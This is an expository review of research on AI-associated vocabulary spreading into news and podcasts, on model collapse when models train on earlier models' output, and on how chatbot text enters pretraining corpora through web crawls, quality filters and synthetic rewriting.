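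Most research on AI vocabulary covers English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, examined 7.1 billion tokens of online news. For each language, Juzek gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared the model's endings with the originals. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones. Many of the words the model overused had similar meanings across languages. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused content words in 24 of the 34 languages, and nouns meaning "importance" or "priority" were in 20.

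Juzek then tracked the 20 content words that the model overused most in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their use in the news rose by 15.1 per cent on average, while the use of words equally common in model and human writing fell by 4.5 per cent. The overused words became more common in 26 languages, including Romanian (+88.9 per cent), German (+70.8 per cent) and English (+25.5 per cent), and less common in eight, including Persian (−33.2 per cent) and Japanese (−29.9 per cent).

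All 34 changes were statistically significant, including the decreases, but with samples this large, even a small change in the mix of news sites would produce significant results. Juzek could not correct for such changes because the collection consists of shuffled sentences with no source information. The word lists also describe GPT models better than others. The ranking of overused English words correlated at 0.85 with Claude Haiku's but only 0.46 with Gemini's. And if German and Romanian journalists both use their words for "emphasise" more often, the two languages have shifted in a similar way, but articles within each language may still vary as much as before.

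### AI words in unscripted speech

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, a study they have since extended to April 2026, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for words such as "delve" in podcasts, because speakers have to produce the words they use in spontaneous conversation, whereas writers can paste them in without choosing them. They kept episodes with at least two speakers taking turns, and used an audio classifier to remove those that sounded scripted. That left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours.

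The team estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by building a synthetic control:

1. They calculated the share of episodes each month that contained the word.
2. They looked for "donor" words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses, leaving out the 20 words closest in meaning, which might have lost ground to the word itself.
3. They chose the 100 donors whose use had followed the most similar path in the six years before ChatGPT.
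4. They combined the donors into a weighted average that matched the word's own path as closely as possible.
5. They continued this average past the release and compared it with the word's actual use.

The invented figures below show the calculation with two donors. They give the percentage of episodes that contain each word.

| Word | Early 2017 | November 2022 | Early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
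| Donor B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Synthetic control (60% A, 40% B) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| "Delve" | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.6 |

"Delve" was already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and so was its synthetic control, so only the gap between them in early 2024 counts as an effect. At that point, "delve" was 44 per cent more common than expected from the control.

Yakura and colleagues found the same 44 per cent increase in "delve" in real science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95 per cent interval of 22 to 63. To check whether chance could explain it, they repeated the procedure for each of the 100 donors, which ChatGPT should not have affected. None departed from its synthetic control as much as "delve" did, which gives a *p*-value of 1 in 101. The increase was about 30 per cent in education and business podcasts and 9 per cent in a sample of all categories,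 while sports podcasts had a slight decrease.

Of the 36 words that GPT models overuse most, 28 became more common relative to their synthetic controls (13 clearly) and eight became less common (two clearly). An analysis of 360,445 academic talks on YouTube found a similar pattern, but speakers often read such talks from notes that a chatbot could have written.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, ran a smaller study of 1,326 episodes from 17 science and technology podcasts. They compared the frequency of 20 AI-associated words before and after 2022. The words became about 23 per cent more common on a weighted average, while their synonyms became 3 per cent more common, which was not a significant change. "Surpass" more than doubled in frequency, but "realm" and "crucial" declined significantly.

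These changes are based on few examples. "Delve" rose by 47 per cent, but only from about 31 uses to about 50 in 22 million words, and the increase was not significant. The team took equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022, but longer episodes raised the *Lex Fridman* podcast's share of all words from 21 to 31 per cent. Some of the change in vocabulary may therefore reflect that podcast's guests and subjects. Anderson and colleagues also suspect that "align" became more common because people were discussing AI alignment.

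Neither podcast study compared speakers with each other. The studies show that the average use of some words has changed, but nobody has shown that speakers sound more alike. A rare word that becomes more common can even make speech more varied.

### Pasted text, adopted words and earlier trends

Words typical of chatbots could be spreading because people publish text that a chatbot wrote or edited, because people have started using the words themselves, or because the words were already becoming more common. The table shows which of these explanations each study design can rule out.

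| Design | Published AI text | Adoption by people | Earlier trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student reports, before and after | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| News in 34 languages, with comparison words | Possible | Possible | Unlikely to explain all of it |
| Petitions, with Australia as a control | Main explanation | Largely excluded | Largely excluded |
| Podcasts, with synonyms for comparison | Largely excluded | Possible | Possible |
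| Podcasts, with synthetic controls | Largely excluded | Likely | Largely excluded |

Juzek's news data cover ten languages and go back to 2012. Some AI words were already slowly becoming more common, but they rose faster after 2022. The petition study largely rules out that people picked up the words themselves, because Australians could also use ChatGPT and lacked only the site's own tool. Anderson and colleagues compare words used in podcasts with their synonyms, but a word and its synonyms may have had different earlier trends, so the study leaves open whether the words would have spread anyway.

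Synthetic controls deal with that problem by matching the trend. Yakura and colleagues also repeated their analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release, and the most overused words showed almost no acceleration after those dates. Podcasters might still read out questions that a chatbot drafted, but this is unlikely to explain the whole increase in the use of these words in episodes selected for spontaneous speech.

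To test directly whether people adopt a chatbot's words, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with one. For each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", the chatbot consistently used one word, determined by random assignment. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time, and only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary. People can therefore pick up words from a chatbot without noticing, but the test came minutes after the game and used everyday words, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts or whether it extends to words like "delve".

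The spread of chatbots' vocabulary to people's own writing probably explains little of the change in published work. "Delve" rose to 44 per cent above its expected level in science and technology podcasts, while Kobak and colleagues found "delves" in 28 times as many biomedical abstracts as expected in 2024. Unless researchers adopt words far more readily in writing than in speech, most of the increase in abstracts came directly from chatbots. In Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak*, Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw the University of Southern California study, says that even people who don't use AI are starting to write like it. This is plausible, but the study's data can't confirm it because they don't reliably separate unaided writing from AI-edited text.

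Adoption can also reverse. In podcasts, "delve" peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15 per cent below its expected level in science and technology and 30 per cent below it in business. People may have encountered the word less as OpenAI's models changed. When editing research abstracts, GPT-3.5 raised the odds that "delve" appeared by a factor of about 380, while GPT-5 slightly lowered them. But less exposure alone would probably have returned people to their old habits, so the fall below the expected level suggests that some speakers now avoid "delve" because it sounds like a chatbot. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which have attracted less attention, have stayed more common than expected.

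## What happens when models train on the output of earlier models?

Researchers study the feedback loop between chatbots and their training data by training a model, having it generate a corpus, training a second model on that corpus, and repeating the process. Some of these experiments produce nonsense within ten generations, while others show almost no damage. The outcome depends mainly on how much human text stays in the corpus and on whether each model favors common patterns even more than its training data did.

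### How rare expressions disappear

The best-known account comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In what they call early model collapse, a model loses the tails of the original distribution. In late model collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original and usually varies much less. They name three sources of error:

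- Statistical error occurs because a finite sample can miss rare events. They consider this the main source.
- Expressivity error occurs when a model can't represent the true distribution, for example when a single bell curve has to fit data with two peaks.
- Approximation error comes from the training procedure and would remain even with unlimited data.

Statistical error alone is enough to cause collapse. In the earlier example, a corpus of 5,000 texts had a 61 per cent chance of missing an expression found in one text out of 10,000. Suppose a model reproduces the frequencies in that corpus perfectly and generates another 5,000 texts, and each later model does the same with the previous model's texts. The chance that the expression is absent rises to 86 per cent by the fifth corpus and 92 per cent by the tenth, because an expression missing from one corpus can't reappear in later ones.

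In the 8 per cent of cases where the expression survives to the tenth corpus, it is on average about 12 times as common as at the start. Chance therefore eliminates most rare expressions and makes a few much more common. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if this continues for long enough, only one item remains. Each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original frequency.

### A normal distribution over 100 generations

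The same thing happens to a quantity such as sentence length. Suppose its values in human writing follow a normal distribution, and each "model" is a normal distribution with the mean and variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 100 sampled values. Values in a sample of *n* lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true mean, so the sample's variance averages 1 − 1/*n* times the true variance.

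If each model's output replaces all earlier data, the average variance falls by 1 per cent every generation. After 100 generations, about 37 per cent of the original variance is left (0.99^100).

If the data accumulate instead, the tenth model learns from the 100 human values and nine sets of 100 generated ones. The factor for generation *k* is then 1 − 1/(100*k*²), which is 0.99 for the first generation, 0.9975 for the second and 0.9999 for the tenth. The losses soon become negligible. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, prove that the share of variance left in the long run is:

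sin(π/√*n*) ÷ (π/√*n*)

For *n* = 100, this is 98.4 per cent.

Repeated sampling can reduce variation and also make the model's mean drift in a random direction. After 100 generations, the mean is typically about 0.8 human standard deviations from the human mean if the data are replaced and 0.13 if they accumulate.

The 37 per cent figure is an average over many runs, and it depends on dividing by *n* when calculating the variance. Statisticians often divide by *n* − 1 to correct for the shortfall, as Shumailov and colleagues do in their proof. The average variance then stays at 100 per cent, but only because the data in a minority of runs become very spread out. Half the runs have less than about 36 per cent of their variance left after 100 generations, and the variance still goes to zero eventually.

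Larger samples slow the process. With 1,000 values per generation, losing the same share of variance would take about 1,000 generations. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) derives an exponential rate of collapse for normal distributions, on a timescale proportional to the sample size.

### Replacing or accumulating text

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model predict the 64 tokens after each block, which produced a corpus as large as the original. They then trained the next model on that corpus and repeated the process for nine generations.

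The experiment measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model trained on the real articles had a perplexity of 34, and this rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations trained without any of the original data. When each generation kept a random 10 per cent of the original data, the damage was minor.

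One prompt was about medieval church towers. The first model continued with muddled architectural history, and the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Most of the generated text became more predictable to the first model, but later generations also produced some text that the first model would almost never have written.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of finite samples because the models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random. A generated corpus of any size would therefore have underrepresented improbable text.

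In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the old data or was added to it. The table shows the results for a 9-million-parameter GPT-2 model, with the published losses converted to perplexity.

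| Training data | Temperature | First model | Fourth model | Tenth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated | 1.0 | 6.2 | 5.7 | |
| Replaced by a larger set each time | 1.0 | 6.2 | 8.8 | |
| Replaced by a set of the same size | 1.0 | 6.2 | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| Accumulated | 0.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | |
| Replaced by a set of the same size | 0.3 | 6.2 | 337 | about 19,000 |

Models trained on accumulated data did slightly better than the first model, perhaps because they were trained for longer. The larger replacement sets matched the accumulated data in size but contained only generated stories. Training on them slowed the damage but didn't prevent it, so the amount of data can't fully explain the benefit of accumulation.

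Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in linear regression, where they could calculate the error exactly. If the first model's error is 1, the hundredth model's is 100 when the data are replaced, about 5.2 when they are replaced by ever larger sets, and about 1.6 when they accumulate. With accumulation, the *i*-th set of data makes up 1/*i* of the corpus when it is added, so its random noise adds only 1/*i*² to the squared error. These additions never total more than π²/6, about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the argument beyond linear regression.

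A developer may not have enough compute to train on an ever-growing corpus. Kazdan and colleagues therefore let the data accumulate but trained each model on a random subset of fixed size. The test loss was higher than with the full corpus but lower than when each model's output replaced the earlier data, and it usually levelled off.

These results are reassuring about average prediction error but less so about variety. The published losses for accumulated stories stop at the fourth model, when a quarter of the corpus was still original. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so even the "real" data was machine-written. In a separate experiment with images of faces, models trained on accumulated data kept major features such as gender but seemed to stop generating details such as glasses.

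In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2024), Guo, Shang and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned models on the output of earlier models and directly measured how varied the resulting text was. They found that vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning became less varied, especially in tasks that call for creativity.

### What sharpening changes

In the normal distribution example, each model tries to reproduce its training data faithfully. A tuned assistant doesn't, because preference tuning makes likely answers likelier. A simple way to represent this is to raise every probability to a power *γ* and rescale. The density of a normal distribution is proportional to:

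exp(−(*x* − mean)² ÷ (2 × variance))

Raising it to the power *γ* multiplies the exponent by *γ*, which is the same as dividing the variance by *γ*. With *γ* = 2, one round of tuning halves the variance, even with unlimited samples. Chance alone would take 69 generations of 100 samples each to halve it. A loss of half is near the upper end of the losses from preference tuning in the experiments described earlier.

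Now suppose that human text, with a variance of 1, makes up a share *f* of every new corpus, and the newest tuned model writes the rest. If the current corpus has variance *V*, the next one has:

*V*_next = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *V* ÷ *γ*

The variance settles where *V*_next equals *V*, which is at:

*V* = *f* ÷ (1 − (1 − *f*) ÷ *γ*)

If *f* = 0.75, which is close to the human share of web pages implied by Visokay and colleagues' estimate, and *γ* = 2, the variance falls from 100 per cent of the human level to 87.5, then to 85.9, and settles at 85.7. The tuned model's output has half that variance, about 43 per cent of the human level. With no machine text in the training data, it would have 50 per cent, so tuning causes most of the narrowing and the loop adds only a little.

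The corpus variance can't fall below *f*, however strong the sharpening, because the variance of the human text doesn't change. But if human text were only 10 per cent of each corpus, the corpus variance would settle at 18 per cent.

The table compares the different set-ups. Accumulation here means that every round adds as much text as the original corpus contained.

| Set-up | Variance after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
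|---|---|---|
| Replace, 100 samples, no sharpening | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| Accumulate, 100 samples, no sharpening | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Replace, unlimited samples, *γ* = 2 | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| Accumulate, unlimited samples, *γ* = 2, no new human text | 34% | 11% |
| 75% human text in each new corpus, unlimited samples, *γ* = 2 | 86% | 86% |

Keeping earlier data in the training set as model output is added limits random errors well, because they partly cancel out. It is much less effective against sharpening, the tendency of each model to favor already common outputs even more, because this pushes every generation in the same direction. Keeping old human text therefore slows the loss of variety, but only a continuing supply of new human text stops it.

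The formula for *V* rests on three assumptions:

- The human and machine texts have the same mean. If the machine mean were one human standard deviation away, the gap would add 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, to the variance. The first mixed corpus would then have 106 per cent of the human variance, which would hide the narrowing.
- Each base model fits a normal distribution with exactly the corpus's mean and variance. A model that also captured the sharper peak of the mixed corpus would narrow slightly more when tuned.
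- The corpus contains only the newest model's text. Keeping older text would slow the change, but the variance would end up at the same level if the human share of new text stayed at *f*.

The same method applies to the average style. Suppose that tuning always adds six words to a model's average sentence, as in the invented table at the start. With *f* = 0.75, the corpus average would settle two words above the human average, and the tuned model's average would settle eight words above it. This assumes that raters always want sentences longer than the model's current ones. If they prefer a particular length, tuning will stop adding words once the model reaches it.

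### Retraining on the answers that people choose

People don't publish everything a model generates. The image generator Midjourney, for example, offers users four pictures, and the JourneyDB dataset contains only those that users chose to enlarge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when new models train on outputs selected this way.

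If users choose from a very large number of candidates according to the Bradley–Terry model, extended to more than two options, one round of retraining on their choices multiplies each candidate's probability by exp(*r*), where *r* is its reward, and then rescales. After *t* rounds, the factor is exp(*t* × *r*). This is the same as the solution for RLHF with *β* = 1/*t*, although nobody has trained a reward model.

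Ten rounds are therefore equivalent to tuning with *β* = 0.1. In the earlier synonym example, a 52.4 per cent preference would raise the favoured word's share from 50 to 72 per cent, or to about 67 per cent if users chose from only four candidates each time. People who ask a chatbot for several drafts and post the best one could have a similar effect, on top of any preference tuning by developers.

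Ferbach and colleagues prove that if models train only on chosen outputs from earlier models, the average reward approaches its maximum and the variance of the reward disappears. Some variety can remain, because outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their relative frequencies. If each training set also contains a fixed share of real data, the model stays within a limited distance of the distribution of that data, but its output still moves towards what users prefer.

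The proof assumes that preferences stay the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a loop in which users' preferences change along with the model. In this loop, the preferences themselves may drift and diversity may be lost, though real data still has a stabilising effect. The podcast evidence that people adopt some of ChatGPT's words makes such a loop plausible, although it concerns what people say, not which answers they prefer.

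### How much human text is enough?

The effect of adding a little real data depends on the type of error. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable for normal distributions when generated data fully replaces real data, and argues that even 1 per cent real data changes the outcome qualitatively. The variance formula is consistent with this if there is no sharpening (*γ* = 1), because the variance then settles at 100 per cent for any share of human text *f* above zero. But with *γ* = 2 and 1 per cent human text, it settles at 2 per cent.

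The amount of real data needed also depends on what has to stay stable. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) finds that enough real data in every generation prevents total collapse, but that guaranteeing the model stays close to its starting distribution requires exponentially less synthetic data than real data. In its simulations, adding synthetic data barely changed the distribution's spread but made the distribution drift further from where it began.

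Ferbach and colleagues are more optimistic about unselected data. An earlier proof of stability covered corpora that were up to a third synthetic. They extend the proof to larger shares, provided that the best available model fits the real data closely enough and that training starts near that model.

*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) accounts for sharpening through the sampling temperature and concludes that models need more human data than earlier work implied. In their analysis, the ratio of human to synthetic data has to grow faster than the number of possible outputs raised to the power of 2.5 if the error is to keep shrinking as that number increases.

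Their theorem gives a ratio of human to synthetic data that is sufficient for stability, but it doesn't show that a corpus with less human data would collapse. The ratio may be far higher than necessary. Suppose the rarest output has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the temperature is 1 and training is perfect. Under their equation, any positive share of human data then leads back to the human distribution. The theorem still requires more than two million human items for each synthetic one.

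More synthetic text is a poor substitute for human text. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that error can stay bounded if the sample size increases fast enough, and Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, similarly finds that collapse occurs unless the data grows fast enough or earlier data is kept. In the normal distribution example, using 100*k*² values in generation *k* would preserve 98.4 per cent of the variance even if earlier data were discarded, but the hundredth generation would need a million values instead of 100.

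*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) tested larger volumes of synthetic data on clinical text and chest X-rays. The volume grew from two to five times the usual level over four generations, but this gave minimal protection. Extra volume reduces only the errors that come from small samples, so other errors probably mattered more here.

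Real models also learn from each other. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent models and data sources as a network, with arrows showing which supply training data to which. A model's error stays under control if every source it learns from is connected, directly or indirectly, to stable data, such as human text. In one example, a model receives stable data but also learns from a second model that trains only on itself. The second model's errors keep growing and pass to the first, so both collapse. Wu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Vu and others, which suggests that models that learn from each other can improve while becoming more alike.

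### Eight definitions of collapse

Researchers disagree about whether model collapse is likely, partly because they define it differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Under three of them, collapse means that a model's average error on real data rises at all, rises catastrophically, or grows without limit. Four others concern the model's distribution, which may lose nearly all its variance, lose or blur together whole categories, lose its tails, or gain invented content. The eighth is a change in how much models improve with more data.

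Whether a result counts as collapse can depend on the definition. When one team repeatedly trained an image model on accumulating data, the model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team reported collapse because the error had increased, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same graph and, because the error had stopped growing, concluded that accumulation had prevented collapse.

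The definition of collapse can also change within a paper. Shumailov and colleagues define it as the loss of the original distribution's tails and of resemblance to the original, but their theorem for normal distributions shows that the average distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the drifting mean, not the vanishing variance.

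Xie and Hu (2026) write in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that collapse is generally considered irreversible. The first claim is plausible if any increase in error counts as collapse. Kazdan and colleagues use the word only for models that become useless, and they consider collapse unlikely. But in their fine-tuning experiments with more than 1,024 real examples, adding synthetic data almost always increased the error. With fewer real examples, a small amount of synthetic data helped.

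### Which forms are plausible for real corpora?

Models descend into nonsense mostly in experiments that discard the human text. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that developers don't work this way, since they keep old data, add new data and filter both. They don't expect average error to rise catastrophically or without limit. Schaeffer also co-wrote both accumulation studies, so those studies aren't independent support for this view, but Shumailov and colleagues also found only slight degradation when they kept 10 per cent of the original data.

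Convergence on a single output is even less likely. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if sampling error were the only cause, the time to total collapse would grow with the size of the corpus, so developers could train trillions of models before noticing it. Sharpening, which the calculation leaves out, would reduce variety much faster, but even strong sharpening can't eliminate it from the human part of a corpus.

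Losing rare material is a realistic risk, and Schaeffer and colleagues expect some loss. In a large corpus, only expressions that occur a handful of times are at risk of disappearing by chance. An expression that occurs 1,000 times has practically no chance of vanishing this way within ten generations. Sharpening can affect much more common expressions. Suppose that people choose one of two synonyms 5 per cent of the time. With *f* = 0.75 and *γ* = 2, that synonym's share would settle at 3.8 per cent in the corpus, so base models would still learn it, but at only about 0.15 per cent in the tuned model's output.

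Small languages and minority groups may be more vulnerable to model collapse, because their texts are already rare in most corpora. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that collapse could affect them earlier and more severely.

A moderate loss of variation is plausible while human text remains a large part of new corpora, and a severe loss is plausible if it becomes a small part. A lasting shift towards the chatbot register is also plausible. Most definitions of collapse wouldn't cover it, because the average error on human text might barely change if every new corpus contained slightly more nominalizations and slightly longer sentences. None of the language-model experiments described here applied preference tuning between generations, so they can't show how large this shift would be.

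## Does chatbot style reach new models through their training data?

Chatbot text can reach a new model in four ways. Developers may collect it from the web with other text, have a model rewrite web pages for pretraining, or use other models' answers as examples in post-training. A finished model can also retrieve AI-written pages when it answers a question. All four happen, but the evidence that they change how new models write is uneven.

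| Route | Is chatbot text present? | Does it change how the new model writes? |
|---|---|---|
| AI pages in web crawls | Yes, in unknown amounts | Conjecture |
| Rewriting web text for pretraining | Yes, by design | Likely |
| Example answers by other models | Yes, by design | Demonstrated |
| Retrieval while answering | Yes, in unknown amounts | Answers narrow in simulations, but the model itself stays the same |

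### An AI page on its way into a corpus

A chatbot-written article about growing beans, posted online in late 2024, would enter Olmo 3's pretraining corpus only if it passed the filters that Ettinger and colleagues describe.

Rule-based filters remove spam, odd symbols and repetition, which are rare in chatbot prose. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) gives some exact rules for FineWeb, another open corpus built from Common Crawl. Its filters dropped pages where no more than 12 per cent of lines ended with punctuation, or at least 67 per cent of lines had fewer than 30 characters. These rules catch menus and lists of links, but an article in full sentences would pass.

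The language filter for Olmo 3 keeps only English pages. This raises the share of AI text, which is more common on English pages than on pages in other languages.

Duplicate filters compare wording. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues looked at the five-word sequences on each page. If two pages have a similarity of *s*, the probability that the filter matches them is:

1 − (1 − *s*^8)^14

The chance that deduplication matches two pages is 77 per cent if they are 75 per cent similar, 5 per cent if they are half similar, and 0.1 per cent if they are 30 per cent similar. If a hundred chatbot articles gave the same advice about beans in different words, nearly all would remain in the data. Karouzos and colleagues found similar meaning in varied wording in Olmo 3's own answers, so removing duplicates probably does little to restore variety of ideas.

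Ettinger and colleagues also kept the most recently crawled page from each group of near-duplicates. If a website had used AI to touch up an old article, the edited version could replace the original.

### Do quality filters favour chatbot prose?

A classifier then gives the bean article a quality score. Ettinger and colleagues trained it to distinguish good examples from ordinary web pages. The good examples included the ChatGPT conversations mentioned earlier, a collection of machine-written assistant answers called OpenHermes 2.5, and human answers from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. OpenHermes and the Reddit answers came from the recipe for DCLM, an earlier open corpus, so any bias towards chatbot prose could affect other models too.

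The score determines how often a page appears in training. In one example, Ettinger and colleagues discard the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of pages and repeat the top 5 per cent seven times. If the pages in between appeared once each and all pages were equally long, the top 5 per cent would supply 39 per cent of the text. If AI pages made up 10 per cent of the top group and 5 per cent of the rest, their share would rise from 5.3 per cent of the original pages to 6.9 per cent of the training text.

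FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb filtered for educational value, relies on a chatbot's judgement more directly. Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, and a small classifier learned to reproduce its scores. Llama's instructions included a "clear and consistent writing style" among the requirements for a fourth point. Penedo and colleagues kept pages that scored at least 3, which removed 92 per cent of the data.

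*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested how much presentation affects such filters by having Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. The average scores from three educational classifiers, including FineWeb-Edu's, rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. Depending on the classifier, 5 to 7 per cent of pages that had scored 2 or less reached 3, which matters because such a filter rejects most pages. FineWeb-Edu's scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

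Some of the leniency comes from Llama 3.1 70B, the model that supplied the original scores. Human raters scored 100 of the pages an average of 0.77 points lower than Llama did, although Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting. Their experiment also can't separate the effect of Wikipedia's layout from that of chatbot phrasing, because an instruction-tuned model wrote every new version.

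Quality filters also change which human writing a base model is trained on. Penedo and colleagues trained one model on FineWeb and another on FineWeb-Edu, then measured each model's perplexity on other kinds of text. Lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

| Text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Academic papers (peS2o collection) | 12.2 | 10.2 |
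| Papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets associated with white Americans | 99 | 192 |
| Tweets associated with African Americans | 247 | 575 |

The filter made academic prose more familiar to the model and informal writing much less familiar. Filtering could therefore move a base model towards the noun-heavy, informational register even if its training data contained no chatbot text, which complicates comparisons of base models from different years. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes a web corpus of about 200 billion tokens whose makers skipped quality filtering to preserve its diversity.

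Other filters can work against uniform AI text. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019 and had 35 models write comments on the same videos. They joined the comments into documents of 256 to 512 tokens and applied a typical series of pretraining filters, including one that removes texts with similar meanings. The human comments and those from a mixture of models that each had a particular angle survived best. Comments from a single model survived less often.

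A filter for similar meanings might therefore remove many of the hundred bean articles that a wording filter would miss. But comments are unusual web text. AI text on real websites comes from many models and prompts, so it may be more like the mixture that survived. These experiments suggest that quality filters favour clear, informational prose regardless of who writes it, but none of them measured how many real AI-written pages pass these filters.

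### AI text in crawls and in base models

*FineWeb*, a 2024 report by Hugging Face on its own web corpus, comes closest to directly testing whether chatbot style reaches new models through web crawls. For each of 96 Common Crawl snapshots, the team trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens. The team also counted seven expressions typical of ChatGPT, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". The frequency of these expressions stayed about the same until spring 2023 and then rose steeply. Some of the increase may come from people writing about chatbots or quoting them, but AI text had clearly reached the crawls.

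Models trained on the last few crawl snapshots did well on standard tests, so the AI text did no drastic harm at this scale. However, Hugging Face compared only the models' test scores, not their writing style. Measuring the style of the same 192 models would have nearly settled whether newer crawls produce base models that write more like chatbots.

The amount of AI text in a finished corpus is also hard to estimate. *SynthSentry* (2026) assumes that every large crawl contains an unknown amount, and proposes a contamination score based only on the corpus's text. The design includes separate checks for legal, clinical and programming text, which is naturally repetitive and could cause false alarms.

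In the register benchmark by Milička and colleagues, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, did best overall in English, while the older davinci-002's texts shifted significantly on three of the six dimensions. This is some indirect evidence against the idea that AI text in the training data spoils a base model's style, because later base models should then do worse. They do think, however, that davinci-002 matched human style so well on Dimension 3 partly because it was the last model not trained on the output of earlier ones.

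This result shows that a base model can continue human prose convincingly even if its training data included some chatbot text. It doesn't show that Llama 3.1 absorbed none of the chatbot register, for several reasons:

- The models differ in much more than their exposure to AI text. Llama 3.1 405B is newer and very large, and may simply be better at following a 500-word sample, which could hide a small loss.
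- The benchmark always supplies human prose to continue. A base model might continue a memoir well and still produce chatbot prose after an opening that resembles it.
- The amount of AI text was probably small. Visokay and colleagues' growth rates imply that fewer than one in ten eligible pages contained any in mid-2024.

It is still conjecture that new models pick up chatbot style from web crawls. Some effect is plausible, because the crawls contain chatbot text and a base model learns to predict whatever is in its corpus. But nobody has compared the register of otherwise identical base models trained with and without that text.

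### Rewriting the web for pretraining

Developers also deliberately add machine-written text to pretraining corpora. *Recycling the Web* (2025), for example, describes a method in which a model writes improved versions of low-quality pages that filters have discarded. The largest such projects are comparable in size to the web crawls. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the makers of Nemotron-CC rephrased two trillion tokens, and that several recent models trained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens.

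Niklaus and colleagues tested which kinds of rewriting help most. In each experiment, an instruction-tuned model rewrote about 10.5 billion tokens of web text from a fixed prompt. The team then trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original, and averaged its scores on 12 tests. The table shows the results when the small model Gemma 3 1B did the rewriting, with two corpora of ordinary web text for comparison.

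| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| High-quality pages from FineWeb | 11.8 |
| DCLM | 13.8 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.3 |
| Half rewritten as lists of questions and answers | 14.5 |
| Half rewritten as tables | 14.8 |
| Half rewritten as maths problems | 15.3 |

Larger rewriting models brought little benefit. With the maths prompt, Gemma 3 27B produced slightly worse training data than the 1B version (14.8 compared with 15.3). The rewriting model's family mattered more than its size. Data from SmolLM2 1.7B averaged 16.6 across the four new formats, compared with 14.5 for Qwen 3, although Qwen 3 followed the instructions better. In a sample of 1,000 maths rewrites, all of Qwen 3's contained a problem and a solution, while only 68 per cent of SmolLM2's had a complete solution.

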